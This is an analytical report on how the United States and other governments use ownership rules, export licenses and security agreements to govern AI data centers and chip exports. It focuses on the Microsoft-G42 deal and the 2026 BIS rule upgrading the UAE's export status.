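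Canada has also supported a domestic AI developer that relies on an American data center operator. In December 2024 the government committed up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company, for computing capacity. Cohere planned to get that capacity from a new data center in Canada run by CoreWeave, an American company.

Japan subsidizes AI computing under its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies, all of them Japanese. The act sets no general cap on foreign shareholdings, so any preference for domestic companies comes from how officials choose among applicants.

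Britain mostly reviews ownership separately from subsidies. Its Subsidy Control Act 2022 requires public bodies to check that a subsidy is proportionate and does not distort competition too much, but it does not bar foreign-owned recipients. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors, including British ones, must notify the government before raising their stake above 25% in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI and data infrastructure.

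### Blacklists compared with domestic control

These programs use two basic designs. A blacklist excludes owners from named countries or on named lists and accepts everyone else. A domestic-control rule accepts a company only if people or companies from the home country, or from the EU, control it. The two can give opposite answers about the same investor:

| Investor | Blacklist with a 25% limit | Domestic-majority rule |
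| --- | --- | --- |
| Emirati fund with 20% of a US cluster | Allowed | Allowed |
| Emirati fund with 60% of a US cluster | Allowed | Barred |
| Chinese company with 30% of a US cluster | Barred | Allowed, if Americans keep control |
| American company with 60% of a French cluster | Allowed | Barred |

American blacklists are harder to use than they look, because a company cannot always just check a name against a list. Chip companies told NIST that they could not easily identify every foreign entity of concern, since some of the criteria depend on past convictions or on who owns a potential partner. NIST conceded that no complete list existed for some categories and expected companies to investigate. Another commenter warned that China could create new entities faster than the government listed them.

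A domestic-majority rule requires simpler evidence. An applicant meets the numerical part by showing that Americans own 51% of its shares, and doesn't need to trace the other 49%. Under the tax law's debt test, a borrower has to be confident about who holds more than 85% of its debt. But most domestic-majority rules also require domestic control, which is a matter of judgment, as it is under the CFIUS rules.

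The details matter most when ownership is layered. Suppose a Chinese company owns 49% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of an American company that runs batteries for a data center. The Chinese company's indirect share is 49% of 60%, or 29.4%.

The CHIPS rule counts indirect holdings, so this structure would exceed its 25% limit, but it seems to comply with the tax law. For corporations, the tax law uses an older rule that does not treat someone who owns less than half of a corporation as owning what that corporation owns. The Chinese company's share of the battery business would then count as zero. If the Singapore holding company were a partnership, the share would count as 29.4% and the project would lose its credit. Legal form should not decide a security question, and the Treasury could fix this through its regulations.

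A domestic-majority rule catches the same structure because a Singapore company owns 60%, and the agency does not need to find out who is behind that company. But an American could buy 51% of a company with money borrowed from a Chinese firm, and the share register would show a domestic majority. The American tax law might miss this too, since the loan is to the shareholder and not to the company. The New York State Bar Association asked the Treasury whether the debt test includes the debts of related parties. An agency should ask where the majority owner got its money, whichever design it uses.

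A domestic-majority rule displaces more capital than a blacklist. In the hypothetical cluster, a blacklist would affect the sovereign fund only if the fund had owners or partners on the list. A domestic-majority rule would make the fund, which holds 60%, cut its stake by at least 11 percentage points. If shareholders had paid the full $9 billion, the company would need to find another buyer for $990 million of shares. If replacement money cost two percentage points more, as assumed earlier, that would add about $20 million a year. If the fund preferred to leave entirely, replacing its $5.4 billion would add $108 million a year.

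The loss could be much larger for a small European country. The United States has many domestic investors able to finance a $9 billion cluster, but a country without a large cloud company may have to choose between an American owner and no cluster. This is a good reason to prefer Canada's approach for ordinary research computing and reserve strict control rules for sites that handle government secrets or the most capable models.

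For American clusters, the blacklist should be the minimum, since few projects depend on Chinese state investors and excluding them has little downside. The harder case is a Gulf fund with close ties to China, which the blacklist does not cover. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department addresses this by also requiring majority domestic ownership. An agency that wanted to keep a friendly foreign majority owner's money could instead accept a proxy agreement, so that the company would not have to replace $5.4 billion.

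## Security assurances for AI chips in the Gulf, 2023 to 2025

The US government can limit what a Gulf fund owns or learns when it invests in an American cluster. If the cluster is in Abu Dhabi, a Gulf company usually owns the building, and the US government's main power is over the chips. It gained that power in October 2023, when BIS extended its controls on advanced AI chips to more groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Federal Register, 2024). Buyers there now needed a license, and BIS could attach security conditions to it.

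### G42's break with Huawei

G42 was the buyer that worried Washington most. The company, chaired by Emirati national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, had shares in Chinese technology firms and Huawei equipment in its data centers. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), Chairman Mike Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, its export blacklist. He cited the company's dealings with Chinese military companies, state-owned firms and intelligence services.

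G42 had already begun to cut these ties. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." The fullest account is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and written by four researchers who visited the country in late 2024. G42 told them it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. It also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value.

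The removal of the hardware is the better supported of the two claims. Microsoft officials told the researchers that their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment, though Microsoft was by then an investor in G42 and wanted the chip licenses. The share sales changed less, because the stakes reportedly went to Sheikh Tahnoon's other fund, Lunate. CSIS called this more of a reorganization than a true divestment. It also found it odd that China had not complained publicly, since it had done so when other countries removed Chinese equipment, and suggested that the Chinese and Emirati governments might have a quiet understanding.

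G42's promises also did not cover its business partners. As of 2021, the state-owned telecom company e& held 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centers in the UAE. In February 2024, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including in data centers. An ownership check limited to G42 would have missed this connection, though the agreement doesn't mean Huawei had any access to Microsoft's sites.

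### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government. The two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today in May 2024.

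The companies have not published the text. The table combines their own statements with press reports.

| Subject | What is public | What is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cyber and physical security | Which standards, and how strictly they apply at each site |
| Customers | G42 checks who uses Microsoft's technology, and Chinese firms may not train models with it | Whether the checks trace a customer's ultimate owners |
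| Use | No surveillance, and no sharing with other governments or militaries without Microsoft's permission | How Microsoft would detect a breach |
| Oversight | A joint committee meets every quarter, and US defense contractors audit the sites | The committee's findings and the audit results |
| Penalties | Microsoft can impose fines and enforce them through arbitration in London | The amounts, and what triggers them |

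The arbitration clause is the strongest of the published terms. Microsoft would not have to sue G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, in an Emirati court, and it said it could seize G42's assets in many countries. But the clause works only if Microsoft chooses to enforce it, and a large fine would reduce the value of Microsoft's own stake in G42 and antagonize the company that builds its data centers. The quarterly committee has a similar conflict of interest, since it consists of the two companies whose compliance it reviews.

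The board seat gives Microsoft more insight into G42's plans than any inspector would have. It also makes Smith a poor independent witness, because he has duties to both companies and both benefit if the US government trusts G42.

The agreement also appears to be limited to the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In late 2024, G42 was building three centers for Microsoft, with 160 megawatts in total. G42 executives told the four visiting researchers that the company could build around 5 gigawatts in the UAE. If it did, the three centers would make up about 3% of the total, and the agreement might not cover the rest.

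### Objections in Congress

Members of Congress objected to the deal and to how little they knew about it. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing, and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage.

Smith said the deal had two phases and that the second could involve exporting model weights. McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to the national security adviser in July that this phase needed much stronger protection than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They noted that the Emirati president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing. They also alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They asked for an official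 intelligence assessment of those ties before the partnership went further. It is unclear whether they received one.

Microsoft replied that the contract required G42 to follow US rules as they changed, and said it would welcome a new legal framework. Smith conceded that the companies had not decided how to protect model weights. The technology for encrypting the weights while they were in use was not yet ready, so one option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted entry. He also called the Commerce Department's approval process "informal", which gave some support to McCaul's complaint.

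Microsoft's executives also argued that Chinese companies would have taken the business if Microsoft had not. Emirati officials told the visiting researchers that American technological leadership was the main reason they were willing to break with China on AI. The offer of chips therefore secured some cooperation, but that cooperation could fade if Huawei could supply comparable chips in large numbers.

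Microsoft (2025) later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed it to address their suggestions. Outsiders cannot tell what changed without seeing the text.

### Microsoft's first license

The Commerce Department approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in September 2024. The conditions emerged in December, from unnamed sources in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. Microsoft had to deny access to the facility to:

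- personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Group D:5 and which include China
- anyone on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions
- people physically in China, the Chinese government, and anyone working for an organization with its headquarters in China

The license also prohibited using the site or its chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

These conditions are firmer than the contract with G42 because they bind Microsoft directly. Microsoft needs export licenses for its business in many countries, so it has far more to lose from a violation than a fine at one site.

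The reported wording leaves some difficult cases open. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Dubai for ten years and works for a French company might or might not count as personnel "from" China. The training ban also does not cover running a finished model, so a Chinese company that rented the chips only to run its own model would not break it. The access rule would stop that company if "access" includes logging in remotely. If the rule covers only people who enter the building, it would be much less effective, because a customer never needs to go there.

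### The Validated End User program

Smith predicted in May 2024 that the talks would result in rules for the whole industry, not just for Microsoft and G42. On October 2, BIS issued the first such rule, which extended its Validated End User program to data centers. BIS had used the program to preapprove trusted buyers in China and India. An approved data center operator could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Operators in any country where the chips required a license could apply, except those in countries under an arms embargo.

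Under the rule in the Federal Register, an application had to include:

- current and potential customers, unless the law forbade naming them
- any business with companies on US blacklists
- physical and computer security at each location, including who on the staff could get in and a personnel security plan
- a plan describing how much computing power each use required
- suppliers, with a plan to keep out prohibited vendors and technology

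The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State evaluated the applicant together and considered whether the applicant's government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology, so a company could not simply apply by itself. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS could tailor conditions to each operator, for example by barring staff who worked for listed companies, and could suspend or revoke the operator's status.

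The reporting duty was the rule's most useful part, but the reports could come too late. The operator had to report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and what they used the computing power for. The report for January through June was due on July 15, so BIS might not learn of a customer that began on January 1 until more than six months later, well after a three-month training run had ended.

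The rule got little use. BIS expected only ten applications, and as of October 2025 no company in the Gulf appeared to have gained the status, according to Chavez. He suggests that the requirements may have been too stringent, or that governments preferred to negotiate separate deals for strategic projects. Both explanations are plausible, the second because a company whose chairman can raise the matter with the White House has less reason to complete a long application.

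### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system. It split the data center program in two according to where a company had its headquarters. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, describes this status as a single authorization. Companies from most other countries, including the UAE, could apply only for national status, which, according to JD Supra, was valid for one country at a time.

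This was in effect a crude ownership condition. Microsoft could qualify for a site in Abu Dhabi on better terms than G42 could for a neighboring site because of where each company had its headquarters. The location of a company's headquarters is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence of who holds the shares or appoints the directors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines also limited where a company with universal status could put its computing power. It could install no more than 7% of its total in any one country outside the list of allies, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million chips could therefore have placed up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. The cap limits how much the company would lose if the host government seized those chips, but it doesn't protect them.

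Companies also needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside the listed countries, or to train them on rented chips for a customer headquartered outside them. Otherwise, a Gulf developer could have rented an American company's cluster to build its own model.

The AI diffusion rule added security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet three of the obligations in the guidelines, which suggests that BIS expected those three to take longer.

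Most companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, told officials not to enforce it, and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The guidelines were still in the published regulations on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that tracks the regulations.

Earlier license requirements stayed in force after the decision not to enforce the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that one of them applies worldwide to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai still needs a license. The October 2023 controls on the Gulf states also remained, and BIS therefore went back to setting conditions license by license.

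### The framework and licenses of 2025

That same month, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments launched the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project was Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt campus that G42 would fund and build. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to systems that G42 operated and 400,000 to American companies with data centers in the UAE.

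The licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable logs, and give US officials a right to inspect. The UAE made broad commitments to protect the technology from diversion. But in October 2025, Chavez found that the detailed conditions and how to enforce them were still unresolved, and that Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft-G42 agreement.

Licenses came slowly, and Microsoft received the new administration's first in September 2025, disclosing it in November. By then, Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), and G42 was still waiting for a license. Nine days after that report, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund and chaired by the crown prince.

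| Buyer | Approved amount | Conditions made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, under President Biden | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips | Limits on access and training, through unnamed sources |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as newer GB300 chips | "Updated and stringent" safeguards, without details |
| G42, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", without details |
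| Humain, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | The same |

G42's allowance is counted in GB300s and Microsoft's in A100 equivalents. On the rough assumption that one GB300 does the work of eight A100s, G42's allowance equals about 280,000 A100s, more than three times the total of 81,900 that Microsoft had disclosed under both administrations. Under the May framework, American operators were to get four chips for every one that G42 ran itself. The publicly known approvals for the UAE in 2025 instead gave G42 the larger share, though other American companies may have received unannounced licenses.

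The department's statement also leaves it unclear whether the requirements were settled before the approvals. The department described the approvals as conditional but added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which could mean that BIS was explaining a finished list or still negotiating one. Negotiating after approval would be worrying, because a buyer that already has its approval has less reason to accept a strict term, unless BIS holds back the shipments until the buyer agrees.

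### Who operates the site

The deals differ most in who runs the computers. The US government can require an American company to operate the site, let a local company operate it under American conditions, or let the local company buy chips freely.

| Design | Example | Who can see what customers do | US response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An American company operates | Microsoft's cloud in G42's data centers | The American company | Penalize a company with large interests at home |
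| A local company operates under conditions | Humain's planned clusters of Nvidia chips | The local company, which reports to BIS | Refuse the next license or blacklist the company |
| A local company buys freely | Purchases that need no license | The local company | Little, short of a new rule |

A Chinese developer could set up a company in Dubai and rent 5,000 chips through it to train a model. If Microsoft runs the site, its staff can see the long training job, compare it with what the customer said it would do, and shut it down. Microsoft has a strong reason to check because it could lose its own license. If a local company runs the site, BIS depends on that company to investigate and report a paying customer. If the local company bought the chips without restrictions, it may have no duty to ask who owns the customer.

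G42 retains influence even when an American company operates the data center, because it still owns the building and controls the physical infrastructure. Chavez warns that a host country's authority over the site could ultimately override American influence. Microsoft could probably lock an intruder out of its software from Seattle, but it could not stop Emirati police from entering the building.

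The Gulf governments have understandable reasons to want the second design. Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country, and officials want to protect it from foreign governments, including the American one. Saudi officials describe Humain's Nvidia clusters as a sovereign asset for training national models. A local operator also wants further licenses, which gives it some incentive to comply with the conditions. That incentive is strongest if the chips arrive in small batches. G42's 35,000 chips are about a third of the 100,000 a year in the preliminary agreement, so BIS can still withhold the rest.

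Small batches also have a drawback, which Chavez illustrates with an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling, and another building. Each addition looks minor, but the site ends up far larger than anything US officials reviewed. A license could prevent this by requiring a new review of the whole campus whenever its total capacity passes a stated level.

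For now, the first design is the safest for training the most capable models, and the second is defensible for smaller clusters if BIS inspects them. The third offers no security in return for the chips. Its supporters can say that it keeps customers away from Huawei, but the Emirati officials who met the visiting researchers accepted the security reasons for controls and objected instead to the delay and the changing rules.

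### Whether the companies kept their promises

The best public evidence on site security comes from the CSIS report, whose four researchers toured a 21-megawatt center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 gave them documents listing more than 100 controls it had voluntarily adopted from the NIST catalog, along with the license requirements, which included inspections and a duty to report violations to BIS. Their observations were consistent with ordinary commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's claims. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but did not fund or review the report.

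Ordinary commercial security practice is designed mainly to stop criminals and prevent privacy breaches, and CSIS questioned whether it would stop a state such as China. The same doubt applies to most data centers in the United States, so it isn't evidence that G42 broke a promise, but it suggests that G42 may have promised too little.

There is much less evidence on diversion. In their letter, McCaul and Moolenaar alleged that G42 had ties to companies evading export controls, but they did not accuse G42 of passing on chips. The Commerce Department promised in November 2025 to monitor G42 and Humain, but its statement included no findings about the chips already in the UAE. Chavez notes that reports of possible diversion to Chinese companies continued even after G42 cut its ties. The July 2026 rule that loosened controls for the UAE suggests that officials were not greatly alarmed, but this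 is indirect evidence at best.

The other assurances come from interested parties. Smith said in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on systems for complying with US law (ARY News, *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*). He was in a position to know, but he also sat on G42's board. The Emirati ambassador presented the approval as a sign of confidence between the governments (Al Otaiba 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*), which is a diplomatic judgment rather than the result of an inspection.

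An official finding of no diversion might mean only that no chips had left the data hall. An inspector can confirm that by counting them, but the count would not reveal whether a Chinese company had rented them through an intermediary. To check for that, BIS needs customer records, logs of what the chips were doing, and someone able to interpret them.

### The call to publish the requirements

The Middle East Institute's call for publication was part of a proposed roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. Some companies and officials subject to the controls want much the same thing. A G42 executive told the visiting researchers that the company was losing customers to less restricted rivals because compliance was so expensive, and wanted the United States to standardize its requirements worldwide. An Emirati official complained that the constantly changing rules made cooperation nearly impossible.

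The main argument for secrecy is that a detailed security plan would help an attacker. This justifies withholding network diagrams, guard schedules and the names of private customers, but not which standard a site must meet, whether Chinese-owned companies may rent chips there, or how often officials inspect it. BIS published this kind of information in 2024, when it set out what a data center had to show to become a validated end user.

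Confidentiality also helps BIS negotiate. If Saudi Arabia could read the UAE's terms, it would demand the most lenient version of each term. But publication would also make it harder for either country to obtain a quiet exemption. A common minimum would still let BIS add stricter terms for particular sites. BIS could also publish the number of inspections and violations each year without identifying the sites. If both governments agreed, Microsoft and G42 could release a redacted version of their agreement without waiting for BIS.

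## The 2026 UAE export rule and its US-ownership condition

BIS had set security conditions on G42's chips through export licenses. On July 10, 2026, a new rule exempted G42 from those licenses until April 6, 2027. To keep the exemption after that, G42 must either apply again or become a "U.S. company", a term the rule does not define.

### Who can buy chips without a license

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a license. The Federal Register text moves the UAE out of two groups that restrict exports related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5, a favored group that includes American allies in Europe and Asia. No other Middle Eastern country, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

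The move to group A:5 could have let every buyer in the UAE import AI chips without a license. The most powerful chips formally need a license for every country, but BIS enforces this only for certain country groups, and the UAE had just left the group that brought it under the requirement. Under the rule, BIS will therefore keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, except for buyers on a new list called Supplement No. 8. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the upgrade does not by itself free up chip exports.

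| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | None |
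| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization is an exception that lets exporters ship some military, satellite and industrial goods without a license. American companies can use it to equip their Emirati data centers with security devices such as thermal imaging cameras.

The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes. After April, an Emirati ministry could still buy chips for itself, but it might need a license if G42 ran them, because the final recipient and every end user must be on the list.

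G42's approval covers the company rather than a particular data center, so the column for its address is blank. The rule also sets no limit on the number of chips. According to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026), the 35,000 chips allowed under G42's November 2025 approval would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster planned for Abu Dhabi would need 350,000. The new rule would let G42 buy them all before April if the manufacturer could deliver them.

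The list covers every subsidiary of the eight American companies, but the only G42 subsidiaries it names are Core42 and G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, which builds G42's data centers, is not on the list. Khazna could presumably still own a building in which Core42 runs the chips, but it might need separate approval to run them itself.

The rule mentions MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm that helped finance Stargate, in a single sentence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* stresses that MGX is not an approved entity, so its chips still need a license. The promise of a favorable review covers applications "involving" MGX, which might include applications from companies it invests in. But BIS can attach security conditions to an MGX license, so in principle it has more control over those chips than over G42's.

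### Security duties inside and outside the rule

The rule does not require guards, network security, staff screening or customer checks at the data centers that receive the chips. Part 744 of the export regulations still applies, and it restricts exports to blacklisted companies and exports for certain weapons and military uses. Most other protections depend on earlier commitments or on officials' judgment.

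| Subject | In the rule | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and network security | Nothing specific | G42's own compliance system |
| Staff screening | Nothing | Conditions on earlier licenses, if they still apply |
| Customers | Part 744 restrictions | A monitoring system that G42 promised |
| Diversion of chips | A reference to the UAE's export controls | A BIS export control officer in the country |
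| Quantity | No limit | A reported 500,000 chips a year for the whole UAE under the May 2025 framework |

G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* describes it as a framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines that would govern the chips G42 bought under license. After a meeting with Emirati officials on March 26, 2026, the State Department said the system was already operational and tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). In February, G42 had announced plans to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for its American chips (The National, 2026).

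These systems may be strict, but the July rule does not mention them. If G42 switched off its compliance system, it would not break any term of the rule, though BIS could remove the company from the list.

The most useful promise concerns a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had agreed to build it, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). In April, however, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea. It is unclear whether the system was working by July. BIS could have delayed the exemption until it was.

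Just Security argues that the rule also removed the limits on remote use by Chinese customers, because BIS had imposed them through licenses. That seems right for new chips, but the rule does not address chips that arrived earlier under license. Their conditions may continue, in which case identical chips in the same data hall could have different restrictions. The 2024 assurance agreement presumably still binds Microsoft and G42, but it appears to cover only Microsoft's systems.

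Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments helped evaluate data center operators under the 2024 Validated End User program, but they have no role under the new rule. Unlike that program, the new rule does not require applicants to name their customers or submit a security plan.

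For Strategic Trade Authorization, BIS will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but the rule gives no criteria for companies that want only the chips. Officials could ask these companies for everything the 2024 program required, or approve them based on a short letter. General standards seem unlikely to come soon. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the agency will not replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

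### What "U.S. company" could mean

The ownership condition appears only in the rule's introductory explanation. The binding text in Supplement No. 8 does not mention ownership and ends G42's and Core42's approval on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS could therefore extend the approval without any change in ownership, and G42 would still seem to need a notice from BIS to keep its approval even if it became US-owned.

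There are at least four plausible readings of "U.S. company":

| Reading | What G42 might do | What would change | What could stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation | Create a parent company in Delaware | US courts would have more power over the parent | Shareholders, managers and site staff |
| Headquarters | Move its head office to the United States | Investigators could reach executives and records more easily | Shareholders and the people running the site |
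| Majority of shares | Sell more than half to Americans | Americans would own most of the company | Emirati control of the board |
| Control | Let Americans choose the board and top managers | Americans would set the rules on staff and customers | The UAE's authority over the land, power supply and police |

Incorporating in the United States would be the cheapest option and would change the least, because the same people could still own G42, run its data centers and approve its customers. It would have some benefit, since the export regulations place extra duties on US persons, including companies organized under American law, and a court could more easily enforce a fine against an American parent.

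Elsewhere, the rule describes the eight approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that head office location matters. For companies tied to China and other arms-embargoed countries, BIS also looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS applied the same test to G42, an American subsidiary of an Emirati parent would not qualify.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. Majority US ownership is a stronger condition than US incorporation, but it does not guarantee American control. If Americans held 51 of every 100 shares with one vote each, and the Emirati owners held the other 49 with ten votes each, the Emiratis would have about 91% of the votes. An American fund could also buy the 51% with capital from Abu Dhabi.

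American control would matter most for who runs the site. The new owners could replace its managers, turn away suspicious customers and share logs with BIS, as far as Emirati law allowed. If they also had large businesses in the United States, they would have more to lose from a violation, as Microsoft does.

None of the four readings directly changes who can rent the chips. Even an American-controlled G42 would have to investigate who owned a Dubai company to discover a Chinese developer behind it, and American shareholders would also profit from a full data center. Ownership doesn't create a duty to check customers, so BIS would have to add one.

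A proxy agreement, in which Americans vote the foreign owner's shares, could give Americans control without a sale. The Emirati owners would keep their profits but lose most of their say over the UAE's leading AI company, so they might well prefer to sell shares and keep special voting rights.

BIS should define the term before G42 restructures, because becoming American could give G42 more than a later expiry date. If BIS moved G42 to the list of American companies, G42 would gain Strategic Trade Authorization and coverage for all its subsidiaries, including Khazna, with no expiry date. G42 could then gain broader rights than it has today through a new head office, without improving security at any of its sites.

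The change could also affect UAE investment in the United States. CFIUS reviews foreign investors, and G42 might no longer count as one if Americans owned and controlled it. The UAE's new status already reduces some mandatory CFIUS filings, according to Latham & Watkins.

### G42's talks about a sale

On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of the report, Bloomberg's unnamed sources also described the option of establishing a new entity in the United States. G42 had made no final decision. A representative said the company was focused on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions.

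Two days before that report, Bloomberg said G42 was considering raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. G42 therefore had a financial reason to talk to American investors as well as a regulatory one. Its shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala.

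The two options Bloomberg described would satisfy different readings of the rule. An American majority shareholder might give Americans real control, while a new American entity could leave the present owners in charge. No sale or restructuring appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

G42 could also apply again. The Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days, so G42 could wait until early March and still expect an answer in time. An application costs far less than a majority stake, so the ownership condition puts little pressure on G42 unless BIS makes clear that it would refuse a new application.

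The need for financing may put more pressure on the company. TNW argues that no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project if it has to keep requalifying for access to chips, and that American ownership is the only structure that does not need renewal. The first point is convincing, but the second overstates how secure American ownership would make G42. BIS issued this rule without public notice or comment, and it could change the list the same way.

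If the approval did expire, G42 would need a license to buy new chips, including replacements, but the rule does not require it to return chips it had already bought. Hardware in large clusters fails constantly, so without a license G42's computing capacity would gradually shrink. The US government could not use the expiry to stop a training run already under way.

### The case for the rule

BIS's reasons are mostly about the alliance. The Federal Register text cites decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also cites India as a precedent, since it was the only earlier Major Defense Partner and later received A:5 status too.

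The rule change also has commercial reasons behind it. Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that it would create revenue opportunities for American technology companies. The UAE also promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, a promise that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) describes as a condition of chip access under the May 2025 framework. The matching investments could help pay for clusters in the United States but do not make those in Abu Dhabi more secure.

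BIS says that the UAE is a regional leader in export controls and that American officials work closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. Those controls deal mainly with goods that cross a border, not with compute rented remotely.

After the rule came out, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would improve AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At a business council event, he stressed the need for a "verified" control regime that combined cyber, physical and logical security with practical compliance measures (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*).

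The rule strengthens security only if G42 gives American officials more access in return for the exemption than it gave them under its licenses, and no such exchange is public. A verified regime could be better than a license, because live monitoring could catch a three-month training run in its first week, while twice-yearly checks of a license condition may miss it. But BIS could have required live monitoring and kept the license.

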